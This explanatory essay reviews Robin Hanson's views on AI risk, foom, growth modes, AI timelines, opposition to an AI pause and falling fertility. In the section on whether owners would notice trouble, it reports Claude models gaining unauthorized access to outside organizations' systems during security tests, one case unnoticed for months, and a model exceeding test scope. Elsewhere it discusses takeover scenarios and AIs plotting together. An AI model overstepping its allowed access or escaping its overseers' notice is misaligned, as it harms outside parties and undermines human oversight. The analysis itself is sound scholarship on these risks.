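# Robin Hanson on falling fertility, cultural drift and AI risk

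## Robin Hanson's forecasts about AI since 2008

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who has written for decades about the social effects of advanced artificial intelligence. He first worked on AI as a researcher, from 1984 to 1993. His university page, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, a doctorate in social science from the California Institute of Technology, and early work on prediction markets, in which people bet on uncertain events. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of ems, which are working emulations of particular human brains on computers.

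Hanson thinks AI doom, meaning the death or permanent disempowerment of humanity through AI, is very unlikely. He also opposes an AI pause, a temporary or indefinite halt to the development of more capable AI. Many supporters of a pause want time to work on alignment (making an AI's goals and conduct match what humans intend). Hanson worries more about the slower danger of falling fertility. In much of the world, the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates, is now below the level of about 2.1 that keeps a population stable. Hanson expects the shrinking population to bring innovation to a halt. He blames cultural drift, his term for a culture's norms and values becoming less adaptive because selection no longer corrects changes in them. Adaptive norms and values help a culture and its people survive and spread, but they are not necessarily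 morally good.

Hanson's views on AI predate his forecast of decline. He developed them in an argument about foom, a scenario in which one AI system improves itself so suddenly and so much that it leaves all rivals behind.

### The 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky

In 2008 Hanson shared the blog Overcoming Bias with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI and the best-known advocate of the view that it may kill everyone. The two argued there from June to December, and the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Yudkowsky expected foom. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of both men's predictions, quotes him putting its timescale at "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

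Yudkowsky's argument starts from what he called an optimization process, anything that reliably hits small targets in a very large space of possibilities. Natural selection does this when it finds the rare arrangements of matter that reproduce well. Human thought does it much faster. He argued that in both cases the part that does the optimizing hardly changes. Genes that build cats don't change how natural selection works, and scientists build on earlier science with the same brain design that the first farmers had. An AI that could understand and rewrite its own code would be able to change the part that does the optimizing, so each improvement could make it better at finding the next.

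Yudkowsky used two equations to distinguish a fixed optimizer from one that improves itself. Let *y* be the level a process has reached and *t* the time. With a fixed optimizer, *y* = *F*(*t*), so progress depends only on time. If the output feeds back into the optimizer, the equation becomes d*y*/d*t* = *F*(*y*), and the speed of progress depends on the level already reached. If the original curve was exponential, *y* = e^*t*, the new equation is d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*. Its solution, *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), goes to infinity at the finite time *C*. Yudkowsky did not think that every self-modifying program would behave like this. He argued that the loop stalls where *F* is flat or bounded, and that this is why a compiler that optimizes its own code does not keep improving. He expected very little to happen below a certain threshold and foom to occur above it.

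Hanson answered with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself, uses each generation of tools to build the next, and emerges only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who set out such a program in 1962. In 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart saw what was coming long before almost anyone else, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed without displacing anybody. Hanson doubted that the team had failed for lack of a few insights. He thought that even a trip forward in time to see modern software would not have made much difference. Good tools,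 he argued, also need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community", which a single team cannot supply. He asked why, if the UberTool plan is unreasonable, the same plan is reasonable for a small team of AI minds.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Better computers made his engineers a little faster, but the engineers did not run on the computers.

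Hanson also tested the theory against history. If changes to the optimizer matter most, human culture should have raised growth rates far more than farming or industry did, but in his data the three jumps are of similar size. He added that the ability to rewrite oneself does not bring the wisdom to do it usefully. Yudkowsky objected that putting self-improving AI in the same class as farming and industry already assumes that similar causes are at work. Hanson replied that his categories came from the economics of growth, where thousands of researchers had tried them out over decades, while Yudkowsky's were new. He still held this view in *Foom Debate, Again*, where he argued that until people see substantial self-growth in AI, existing ideas about growth should shape how they think about it.

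Hanson and Yudkowsky met again for a live debate in June 2011. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers and industrialists did of theirs. Hanson opposed it, and in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* he called it quite unlikely that one AI team could go from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks. Both men expected major change, and Hanson himself forecasts very fast growth, but they disagreed about how concentrated that growth would be.

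### Growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted a sum of exponential curves, each with its own doubling time, to a series of world output that reaches back two million years. Nobody measured output for most of that time, so the series relies on population estimates and the rough rule that people lived near subsistence.

| Growth mode | Output doubled every | Became dominant |
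|---|---|---|
| Hunters | 230,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farmers | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

The unnamed mode has no obvious meaning. It seems to be there because industry took over gradually, and a plain sum of curves cannot reproduce that without an extra mode.

To estimate the next mode, Hanson treated the earlier speed-ups as samples of how large a speed-up can be. The move from hunting to farming cut the doubling time by a factor of about 270. Hunters grew about 150 times faster than the largest animal brains had grown before them. Dividing a doubling time of 15 years by these factors gives an economy that doubles every three to five weeks. The smaller speed-ups in the move to industry give a doubling time of one to four years. In a mailing-list message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) thought the change might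 come "within the next 50 years or so".

In *AI Risk Again*, published in March 2023, Hanson (2023) gave a much less precise date for the transition, expecting it some time in the next few centuries. He expected it to last roughly a decade, after which output would double every few months or faster. He thought AI, perhaps in the form of ems, was the most likely cause, and pointed out that a fully automated factory can already double in a few months.

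A handful of past transitions is a very small sample for predicting another, and the fitted curves do not explain what causes a transition. One part of the 1998 paper has held up poorly. In the version Hanson preferred, where old and new modes can help or displace each other, the economy was still moving toward a doubling time of about six years. In 2023 he still put the current figure at fifteen. The broader claim, that growth has jumped by large factors and could do so again, does not depend on the six-year figure.

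### Timelines and the share of jobs automated

Hanson used other evidence to forecast when human-level AI would arrive. In September 2019 he told AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, that it was probably at least a century away and perhaps several. The transcript, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, shows that much of this forecast depends on what he calls lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few big pieces.

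If human-level AI is expected in about 200 years and will come from a single large advance, the chance of it arriving in any given year is about one in 200. Hanson agreed that this would be reason enough to prepare now. If it will come from many small advances, the date can vary much less, and the chance of it arriving next year is far lower. Hanson thought small advances were the norm. He pointed out that the few most-cited papers in any academic field account for a fairly small share of its citations, and that the best locomotives improved rather smoothly from about 1800 on. He admitted that AlphaGo, the program that had recently beaten the top players of the board game Go, was a large advance, but said it was no larger than others in seventy years of computing.

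He was also wary of the dates AI researchers predict. They tend to say machines will match humans in 40 or 50 years. When a survey asked when most people would lose their jobs, the answers were about twice as long, even though employers would presumably switch to computers once they could do the same work for less money.

His later statements are shorter but contain similar forecasts. In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT appeared, Hanson wrote in the Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* that AIs were "at least decades" from being able to replace humans on most job tasks. In July 2024 he debated Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. When Shapira asked whether humans might still do some jobs better than AI in 2100, Hanson said that this was "not at all crazy".

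For these dates, Hanson measures progress by the share of jobs, or of the economy, that machines have taken over because they do the work more cheaply. He distrusts impressive demonstrations because every earlier boom had them. In the 1960s people thought a machine that could play chess could do anything, and they underestimated how many different tasks and settings ordinary work involves. Paid jobs test whether a machine can handle that variety, and people can track over decades what share of them machines have taken over.

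Shapira's answer was to watch how many domains AI has entered and how strong it is in each. A self-driving car that handles more of the odd situations in San Francisco shows progress long before many drivers lose their jobs. Hanson replied that he would need a theory of why the long trend was about to change, and a reason to believe that theory.

Others who forecast AI share some of Shapira's doubt. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the speakers note that extrapolating the automated share of the economy, as Hanson likes to do, gives a timeline of centuries. They reject that timeline, though the episode's title shows that they don't expect AGI soon either. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests why the job measure could mislead. Its author gives even odds that AI will go from doing 90 percent of knowledge jobs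 to outclassing the top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields in less than four years. He expects businesses to take longer than that to adopt the earlier systems. If so, the share of jobs automated could still look modest when superhuman AI arrives, which would be too late to warn anyone relying on that measure alone.

### How the forecasts stand in late 2026

The two measures now give very different results. Measured by ability, AI has advanced enormously since 2019. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI's AI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. AI agents often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

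Employment has changed far less. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics (*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026).

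This counts most against the estimate of a century or more. In 2019 Hanson could say that AlphaGo worked in a narrow and simplified setting and that experienced researchers thought human-level AI was not close. The first point is much weaker now that general systems both prove theorems and write software. Their progress also counts against the 2023 forecast, which concerned what AIs would be *able* to do, so slow adoption by employers doesn't defend it. Still, most paid work is neither proving theorems nor writing software, and only three years have passed. The remark about 2100 is safe for now, since it requires only that people remain better at some jobs.

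Fast AI progress is consistent with Hanson's growth-mode forecast, in which AI is the likely cause of the next jump in growth. If anything, it fits the date he gave in 1998 better than the vaguer one he gave in 2023.

The evidence so far leans Hanson's way on foom. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, Decrypt, October 2026). The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That is roughly what one would expect if progress consists of many small gains. But in an interview the next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster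 Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). A steady climb also doesn't refute Yudkowsky, whose theory allows for slow self-improvement up to the threshold.

Hanson saw little to revise in his forecasts. In his February post *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson (2026) wrote that recent events had not taught people much more about the social impact of future AI, and that most complaints about AI are complaints about the future. He wrote this before the many proofs of that autumn. His claim was also about AI's effect on society, which he judges by jobs, and he had seen little new data on those.

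*Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, his own list of appearances, includes more than a dozen items on AI risk from March to May 2023, among them a discussion with Jaan Tallinn for the magazine *Reason* titled "Should We Pause A.I.?". His fertility posts forecasting decline followed that autumn, and his posts on cultural drift in 2024. He was already interested in population, and the same list includes interviews on it from 2022. But when Hanson argued against slowing AI in March 2023, he said that it is difficult to control systems nobody has yet built and that fearful regulation had stifled nuclear power, and he did not mention birth rates. His case against a pause did not at first depend on the fertility forecast, so someone who rejects that forecast would still need to answer his earlier arguments.

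## Why Hanson thinks AI doom unlikely and opposes a pause

Hanson made his fullest case against a pause in April 2023, in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, which responded to two proposals. The first was an open letter published in March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, calling for a six-month moratorium on certain AI research. Ten thousand people had signed it by the time Hanson wrote, and Humanist Perspectives later put the number above 33,700. The second came from Yudkowsky, who called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide shutdown of AI research.

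In his May 2023 post *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, Hanson quoted a YouGov survey of 20,810 American adults in which 69 percent supported the milder proposal, a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development.

### What foom requires

Hanson began his essay with the fears he found most reasonable and left foom to the end. He thought people underrated how many separate things it requires:

- An AI that tries to improve itself finds a way to do so that is far faster than any earlier method.
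- The method works across a very wide range of tasks.
- It goes on working over a great many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of improvement.
- The AI becomes an agent that acts generally to achieve its goals, where before it was a tool that others controlled.
- Its goals change radically as it grows.
- Its owners don't notice, although they test and monitor it heavily.

In the last step, the AI kills everyone because its new goals make people more valuable to it as atoms than for anything they can do. Hanson put the probability of the whole scenario at "much less than one percent". He argued that very sudden technical advances are rare, that few technologies improve abilities broadly, and that a single project rarely keeps a powerful technology secret for long. A technology with all three features would be even rarer.

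He gave no figures for the individual conditions, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate the argument. Suppose each of the six has a 40 percent chance and they are independent. The chance of all six is then 0.4^6, or about 0.4 percent, even though no single condition is far-fetched. Now suppose they tend to occur together, so that each still has a 40 percent chance taken alone, but once the first holds, each later one has an 80 percent chance given those before it. The chance of all six is then 0.4 × 0.8^5, or about 13 percent, which is 32 times as large.

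These conditions are likely to be somewhat correlated. A method that improved an AI by many orders of magnitude would probably work on many tasks, and very fast growth would leave the owners little time to notice anything. Hanson argued that each condition is rare, but said much less about whether one makes the next more likely.

The list may also be too long. In *Linkpost What are reasonable AI fears by Robin Hanson 2023*, a discussion of the essay on the LessWrong forum, one reader pointed out that the AI's goals need not change as it grows, because they could be wrong from the start. Without that condition, the independent product rises to about 1 percent and the correlated one to 16 percent. The same reader expected people to turn language models into agents simply by calling them repeatedly. That has happened, at least in the weak sense that AI agents now carry out long tasks with little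 supervision.

Shapira thinks doom needs even fewer assumptions. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, his reply to Hanson's March 2023 post, rests mostly on the assumption that fairly simple designs exist for an AI that can plan its way to almost any outcome. If researchers come across such a design, broad ability and enormous gains follow without further coincidences. Hanson answered in the comments that Shapira offered no basis for estimating how often such leaps occur and appealed only to uncertainty. Shapira could not see why anyone would be more than 90 percent confident that progress would go at a survivable pace.

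Hanson and Shapira also disagree about whether past growth is any guide. Shapira compared the question to predicting whether a single 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would cause human extinction. He argued that the sensible method is to work out what the explosion would do, and that nobody would be reassured that earlier economic transitions took much longer than a few minutes. In his write-up of their 2024 debate, *To get Robin worried about AI doom, I'd need to convince him*, he applied this to Hanson's own view that the spread of innovations mattered more to past growth than their invention. Shapira replied that a discovery would spread inside one giant AI in under a millisecond, which would remove a main limit on earlier growth.

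This is a good objection to using the trends as a ceiling, since a trend can end when its cause does. But it doesn't show that foom is likely. To show that, Shapira needs his claim about simple designs, which can't be tested against the growth record.

Hanson is not alone in thinking an AI catastrophe unlikely. He quoted a study by Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock in which participants estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 that left fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median estimate was 0.38 percent among superforecasters, who have strong records in prediction, and 3.9 percent among AI experts. But these estimates cover every way AI might cause such a catastrophe, while Hanson's "much less than one percent" covers only foom.

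### Competition under law

Hanson thinks the most likely future resembles present-day capitalism, but with faster change. Many organizations supply many AIs, and each of the best has rivals of similar ability. Makers and customers roughly choose the AIs' values, see them in everyday behaviour, and test them in unusual situations. They have good reason to look for alignment mistakes because they suffer from most of them. The worst failures would resemble a military coup or managers stealing from a firm's owners, which usually leave the rest of the world unharmed. In the Quillette essay, Hanson suggests extending liability law, and perhaps requiring insurance, where outsiders could suffer more than the organization at fault.

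He took sudden job loss more seriously. As AIs become more valuable, wealth should shift toward the AIs themselves and toward whoever owns them or the hardware, energy, patents and land they need. Almost everyone today owns very little of these assets. If the shift came quickly, most people would lose their wages, and without enough charity they might starve. Some propose that governments tax local AI activity to pay for a basic income, but Hanson pointed out that the new economy might be concentrated in a few places. He preferred "robots-took-most-jobs insurance", which would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of AI-related assets, and only if AI had suddenly taken most jobs. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* he also accepted a special liability rule for foom and a requirement to train AIs within secure operating systems.

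Hanson wrote that a coalition of AIs and their human allies might seize everyone else's property, and that most humans might then die. But he said such a grab is possible without AI, since working adults could kill all the retirees today and take what they own. In his view, the threat of punishment and disapproval, and the fear that one grab would lead to another with different victims, prevent this far more than kindness does. He expected the same pressures to restrain AIs. He also advised against enslaving any AI that might resent it. AIs are easy to copy, so competition would push their wages down to about subsistence, and their owners would give up little by freeing them.

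Hanson expects AIs to think roughly like humans because they must fit into jobs made for humans. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, finds this under-argued. He replies that training an AI to fit into the economy doesn't show that it will share human values. An employee can do a job very well without caring about the firm. Carlsmith also doubts that laws protecting humans would still bind AIs once AIs held most of the hard power.

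The point about power is more damaging, because Hanson's explanation of peace depends on punishment. Retirees are safe because the police and courts are stronger than anyone who would rob them. If AIs ran the police and courts, humans would rely on some AIs to punish others.

That could still work if AIs don't side with each other just because they are AIs. One reader of Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson on this ground. Clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else in a fight, but they have never united as a group, because their interests differ. AIs might be similarly divided. A plotter would have to tell other AIs about the plan, and any of them could reveal it. An AI trained to catch deception would have no special reason to spare another AI. Another reader replied that this assumes many of the AIs are already reliably aligned. Shapira noted that tens of millions of people coordinate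 as a state, and asked why AIs should all counteract one another.

This defence makes it less plausible that all AIs would behave as one. It is weakest where many AIs are copies of a single model, because they would all share any flaw from training. Even if AIs did split into rival factions, people with little power in any of them might not be safe.

### Would the owners notice?

Hanson relies on owners' vigilance both when he argues that ordinary AIs will stay lawful and when he argues that foom is unlikely. In the comments on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he argued that critics cannot cite an AI's superintelligence to explain why its owners fail to notice its early growth, because it isn't superintelligent yet at that stage. Other commenters replied that owners miss faults in ordinary software all the time. Heartbleed, a flaw in an encryption library that much of the internet used, went undiscovered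 for about two years.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published direct evidence in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, from January, and discovered it only in August while gathering transcripts for the outside evaluator METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

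So a company with strong reasons to watch its models overlooked a break-in by one of them for about seven months. Hanson could fairly answer that Anthropic did search on an enormous scale and published what it found. The models' goals had not changed radically either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed weak operational security, motivated reasoning by the models and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. But the case fits badly with his expectation that makers and customers bear most of the cost of alignment mistakes, because the model broke into systems that belonged to others.

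The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience with an Anthropic model that it had deliberately given internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations.

Hanson is probably right that owners want to know what their AIs are doing, but that only helps if the monitoring works. The chance that owners miss something important now looks higher than he assumed in 2023. On its own, this doesn't raise his estimate much. In the invented example with independent conditions, raising that chance from 40 to 80 percent only doubles the total probability, from 0.4 to 0.8 percent.

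### AIs as descendants

In the August 2023 Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, Hanson also argued that fighting AIs would be an evolutionary mistake, even if they eventually displaced humans. He called human-level AIs "literally our descendants", and natural selection favours instincts for helping one's descendants, even very different ones. He defined genes as whatever parts of people code for their behaviour and their descendants' behaviour, and argued that for at least ten thousand years most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not DNA. In his view, people are now giving AIs tendencies toward things like friendship, music, law and inquiry, which those AIs will pass on to the AIs they help build.

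Hanson compared the fear of AI to a proposal that nobody should ever leave Earth, because space is so much bigger that the people living there would eventually dominate and might even kill everyone on Earth. He thought the proposal plainly wrong, since no space people exist yet and any future ones would be descendants of people alive now. He sees AIs as descendants also, ones who spread out into the space of possible minds.

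Hanson doubts that human descendants would share our values. In May 2023 he published "To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI" on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, asking readers to picture a future that had somehow prevented AIs from ever taking control. A month earlier, in "AI fear is mostly fear of future", he had explained why such a future would still be troubling. He argued that human culture is very flexible and that over the last 100,000 years it has changed at rates that roughly track technology and the economy. He expected those rates to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If he is right, people's biological descendants will soon have very different values, perhaps while the older generation is still alive. Hanson concluded that most fear of AI is fear of the future, and that people usually escape this fear by not picturing the future clearly.

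Others question how much values have changed. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked Hanson about this. He answered with a list that included gender, family, work and religion.

Hanson attributes people's greater fear of AIs than of their own great-grandchildren to othering, which means treating a group as alien and hostile because it is different. After recording conversations with more than a dozen people about AI risk, he wrote that the best single explanation of their disagreements was how strongly each sided with humans against AIs. Those who sided more strongly with humans also expected AIs to be more selfish, more deceptive and better at plotting together. He took this pattern as evidence that partiality toward humans drives these opinions.

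The clustering also has a simpler explanation. Someone who concludes that training gives poor control over an AI's goals will, for that reason alone, expect more deception and more danger. Hanson granted that seeing differences can cause othering as well as result from it, so the correlation does little to show which causes which. Carlsmith adds that Yudkowsky and others like him don't mind that AIs are made of silicon, and are generally willing to care about the welfare of digital minds. He also points out that some kinds of difference, such as a willingness to murder, are reasonable to fear.

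Carlsmith takes the claim about changing values more seriously, but thinks it supports more control over the future, which Hanson doesn't want. If future humans would come to hold values that people today would find horrifying even after full reflection, then anyone who cares whether the future is good has a reason to exert more control over human descendants as well as AIs. Hanson's supporters might reply that people today are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix everyone's values. Carlsmith says this is the wrong test, since almost any being is glad of the process that gave it its values. He asks instead whether the Greeks themselves would be glad on reflection. They might be, if argument could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong. But Hanson denies that reason had much to do with the change in values, so he cannot easily use that answer. Carlsmith admits that controlling future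 people's values still makes him uncomfortable, and credits Hanson with noticing the problem.

Hanson can avoid this problem by caring less about whether descendants share his values, and in 2023 he said he saw no strong reason to favour humans over AIs. That position is coherent, but it is a moral one that facts about natural selection can't establish. He later came to see changes in values as a danger in themselves. He also overlooks that a person can accept very strange descendants and still object to being killed by them. Hanson conceded that a single AI that "foomed", or rapidly improved itself, would be less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans than a whole changing world would be.

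### Waiting or pausing

Hanson's argument allows that AI could cause serious problems. He favors waiting to address them because people will understand them better later, and because resources spent now can't be used for other things. *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, a summary of his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, records his view that "concrete signatures of problems" will appear before it is too late. He also worries that if voters stop AI, they may stop the next big change as well, and so on until progress ends. He wrote that the public once foresaw a nuclear-powered future with unusual clarity and in effect voted against it.

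Hanson's policy of waiting for concrete problems works only if small failures come before large ones. Yudkowsky expects a critical first attempt with no chance to learn from mistakes, and Hanson's policy would fail completely against that danger. The incidents of 2026 somewhat support Hanson on this point, since they were limited failures that gave warning. But they also make further waiting harder to defend, because they are fairly concrete problems of the kind he was waiting for.

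Proposals for a pause have become more varied since 2023. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called in November for a pause in training the most advanced AI models. Another panellist, Max Hodak, objected that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a conditional version in which one company stops training, moves its staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if its rivals don't stop too. This avoids much of the surveillance Hodak feared, but it depends on rivals pausing as well.

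Anthropic then put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted time to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces a passage in which Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a general pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

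Hanson does not seem to have commented publicly on the delay in its first few days. His 2023 arguments give him little reason to object to it, since he opposed making everyone stop and expected firms to take care on their own. Amodei's reasoning fits those arguments less well. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Hanson counts on competition to make AI companies careful, but here it put a company at a disadvantage for taking care.

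## How falling fertility could bring innovation to a halt

Hanson worried about birth rates long before they changed his forecast. His index *My Fertility Posts* shows that in November 2010 he guessed that fertility was the world's biggest problem. His posts predicting a long decline began on 21 August 2023 with *Shrinking Economies Don’t Innovate*. A month later, in *Can Govt Debt Solve Fertility?*, he wrote that the future he expected by default had changed greatly over the past month. He had previously expected growth to continue until a much faster growth mode appeared within a century or two.

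He described the new forecast on 13 October in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*. In this forecast, fertility stays below replacement, so the population peaks and then falls. The economy shrinks too, and innovation stops. The decline starts in about 40 years and lasts several centuries. It ends when groups that keep apart from the wider culture and have many children, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, become numerous enough to make the world's population grow again. Even then, Hanson expects innovation to resume only after the economy passes its old peak, and to include only what Amish-like people allow. He listed human-level AI among the "off chances" that might prevent all this.

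### How fast the population could fall

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Dean Spears put world fertility at around six children per woman in 1800, five in 1950 and 2.3 now. He cited United Nations projections that the average will reach two in 2064 and the population will peak in 2084. According to estimates from 2026, world fertility is already below replacement, which would bring the peak forward. Hanson has always expected an earlier peak, and in September 2023 he put it roughly thirty years away. In a December 2023 interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 213*), he pointed out that demographers had predicted for decades that fertility would settle at replacement, but it fell well below.

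The American rate is about 1.57, according to *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*. Rates can dip for a while when women postpone having children, but postponement alone is unlikely to explain such a long and widespread fall. The economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine, in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* (revised January 2026), argue that short-term changes in incomes or prices don't explain it either. They point to a broad shift in adults' priorities, including changing norms about parenthood. If they are right, an improving economy is less likely to bring a recovery.

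Suppose a generation lasts 25 years and women have *F* children each. Two parents produce *F* children, so each generation is *F*/2 times as large as the last, and a population of *N*₀ becomes

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × (*F*/2)^(*t*/25)

after *t* years. Starting from 10 billion, a fertility of 1.0 leaves one person after about 830 years. A fertility of 1.4 takes about 1,610 years. Hanson's own figure for 1.4, in a passage reproduced in Managerial Econ's *Declining fertility rates* (2023), is 1,660. That is exactly twice 830, so he probably let the population halve every two generations, the rule of thumb that also appears on the podcast Minds Almost Meeting. Strictly, this requires a fertility of √2, or about 1.41.

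Hanson thinks extinction is unlikely because something should raise fertility first. The first two centuries matter more to his forecast. The population falls to a tenth of its peak in about 160 years at a fertility rate of 1.4, and in 83 years at a rate of 1.0.

### From fewer people to less innovation

Hanson attributes most economic growth to innovation. People find the easiest and most valuable innovations first, which should slow growth, but greater wealth and knowledge also help them search better, which should speed it up. Since growth has been roughly exponential within each growth mode, he concludes that the two effects more or less balance. A growing economy then produces a similar number of innovations each year, and each raises the value of some industry by a similar percentage. If the economy shrinks to a tenth of its peak, he expects it to produce at most a tenth as many.

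Readers of Overcoming Bias objected that this would slow innovation rather than stop it. They are right that some innovation would still happen in any given year. Hanson told Rutt that at a tenth of the peak rate, what once took ten years would take a hundred. But the rate keeps falling as long as the decline continues, so the total amount of future innovation is finite.

Suppose that progress is proportional to population and that population falls at a constant rate *r* per year. However long the decline lasts, it then yields no more total progress than 1/*r* years at the pace before the decline. A fertility rate of 1.4 children per woman makes *r* about 1.43 percent, which leaves about 70 years' worth of progress, while a rate of 1.0 leaves 36 years' worth.

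Hanson made his own estimate on 1 January 2024 in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*. He assumed that innovation depends on the world's total output, which doubles every *D* years before the peak and halves every *H* years after it. Everything a shrinking economy produces, added up forever, equals what a growing economy of the same starting size produces in

*T* = *D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*)

years. Hanson set *D* at 23.9 years and put the peak 30 years away, so the innovation still to come is 30 + *T* years' worth. He used halving times of 30, 60 and 120 years. With 30-year generations, the first two correspond to fertility rates of about 1.05 and 1.48.

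| Economy halves every | Progress after the peak, simple illustration | Progress after the peak, Hanson's formula | Hanson's total from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 43 years | 28 years | 58 years |
| 60 years | 87 years | 43 years | 73 years |
| 120 years | 173 years | 62 years | 92 years |

The simple illustration gives more progress because it assumes that a given number of people always achieves the same percentage improvement. In Hanson's version, a growing economy needs ever more output to keep improving at a steady rate, so a shrinking one gets less and less improvement from what it produces.

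Hanson concluded that the world should expect no more than a century's worth of further innovation, and "maybe only a half century". The upper limit depends heavily on when the population starts to decline. If it peaks in 2084, as the UN projects, his formula gives between 88 and 122 years' worth.

The economist Charles Jones has a more general model, which Hanson summarizes in *Shrinking Economies Don’t Innovate*. World output is *Y* = *A*^*a* × *N*, where *A* is the level of technology and *N* is population. Technology improves at a rate proportional to *N*^*b* × *A*^*c*. The exponent *b* measures how much extra people speed up progress, and *c* measures how much existing technology does. If *b* and *c* both equal 1, the model reduces to the simple illustration. If *c* is below 1, each advance makes the next percentage gain harder to achieve, so less progress is still to come. In both cases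 technological growth slows toward zero as population falls. Only a *c* well above 1 would let technology speed up its own growth enough to make up for the missing people.

In Jones's model, output per person levels off but doesn't fall. Hanson expects something worse, because a shrinking economy also loses the benefits of scale. Much modern technology has high fixed costs, which pay off only when many people use it. He expects a smaller world economy to have less specialization, fewer cities and less variety in software. He also thinks countries promote innovation largely because they fear falling behind their rivals, and that they will care less about it once everyone is innovating slowly.

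No country yet offers a proper test of whether falling fertility would halt innovation. South Korea has lost roughly two million people of working age in six years, and the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde said on the Works in Progress podcast that its economy still grows by 2 to 3 percent a year, down from 5 or 6. But South Korea can use inventions from other countries, while a world with a shrinking population would have no outside source of them.

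### Could fewer people, or machines, keep innovating?

One reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that the world innovated a lot over the last two centuries with far fewer people. On Hanson's account, this was possible because those people had easier discoveries left to make. A future world of one billion people would have to make the harder ones, though it would have much better tools.

Another reader, in the comments on Overcoming Bias, argued that a tiny percentage of people in a few countries have done most of the innovating, so total population is the wrong thing to count. A smaller world could innovate more if a larger share of its people took part. Hanson thinks this unlikely because firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation without much success. That is a fair reason to doubt new policies, but it doesn't apply to the many people who will gain an education as their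 countries get richer. How much they would help depends on the model. Doubling research per person doubles the progress left after the peak in the simple illustration, but adds only about 19 years in Hanson's formula if output halves every 60 years.

Machines could also do the work of the missing researchers. Hanson grants that human-level AI would let the economy keep growing if it is cheap enough and arrives before the decline goes too far. In January 2024 he thought building it in time would be "quite a challenge", and he warned that policies to slow AI would make this harder.

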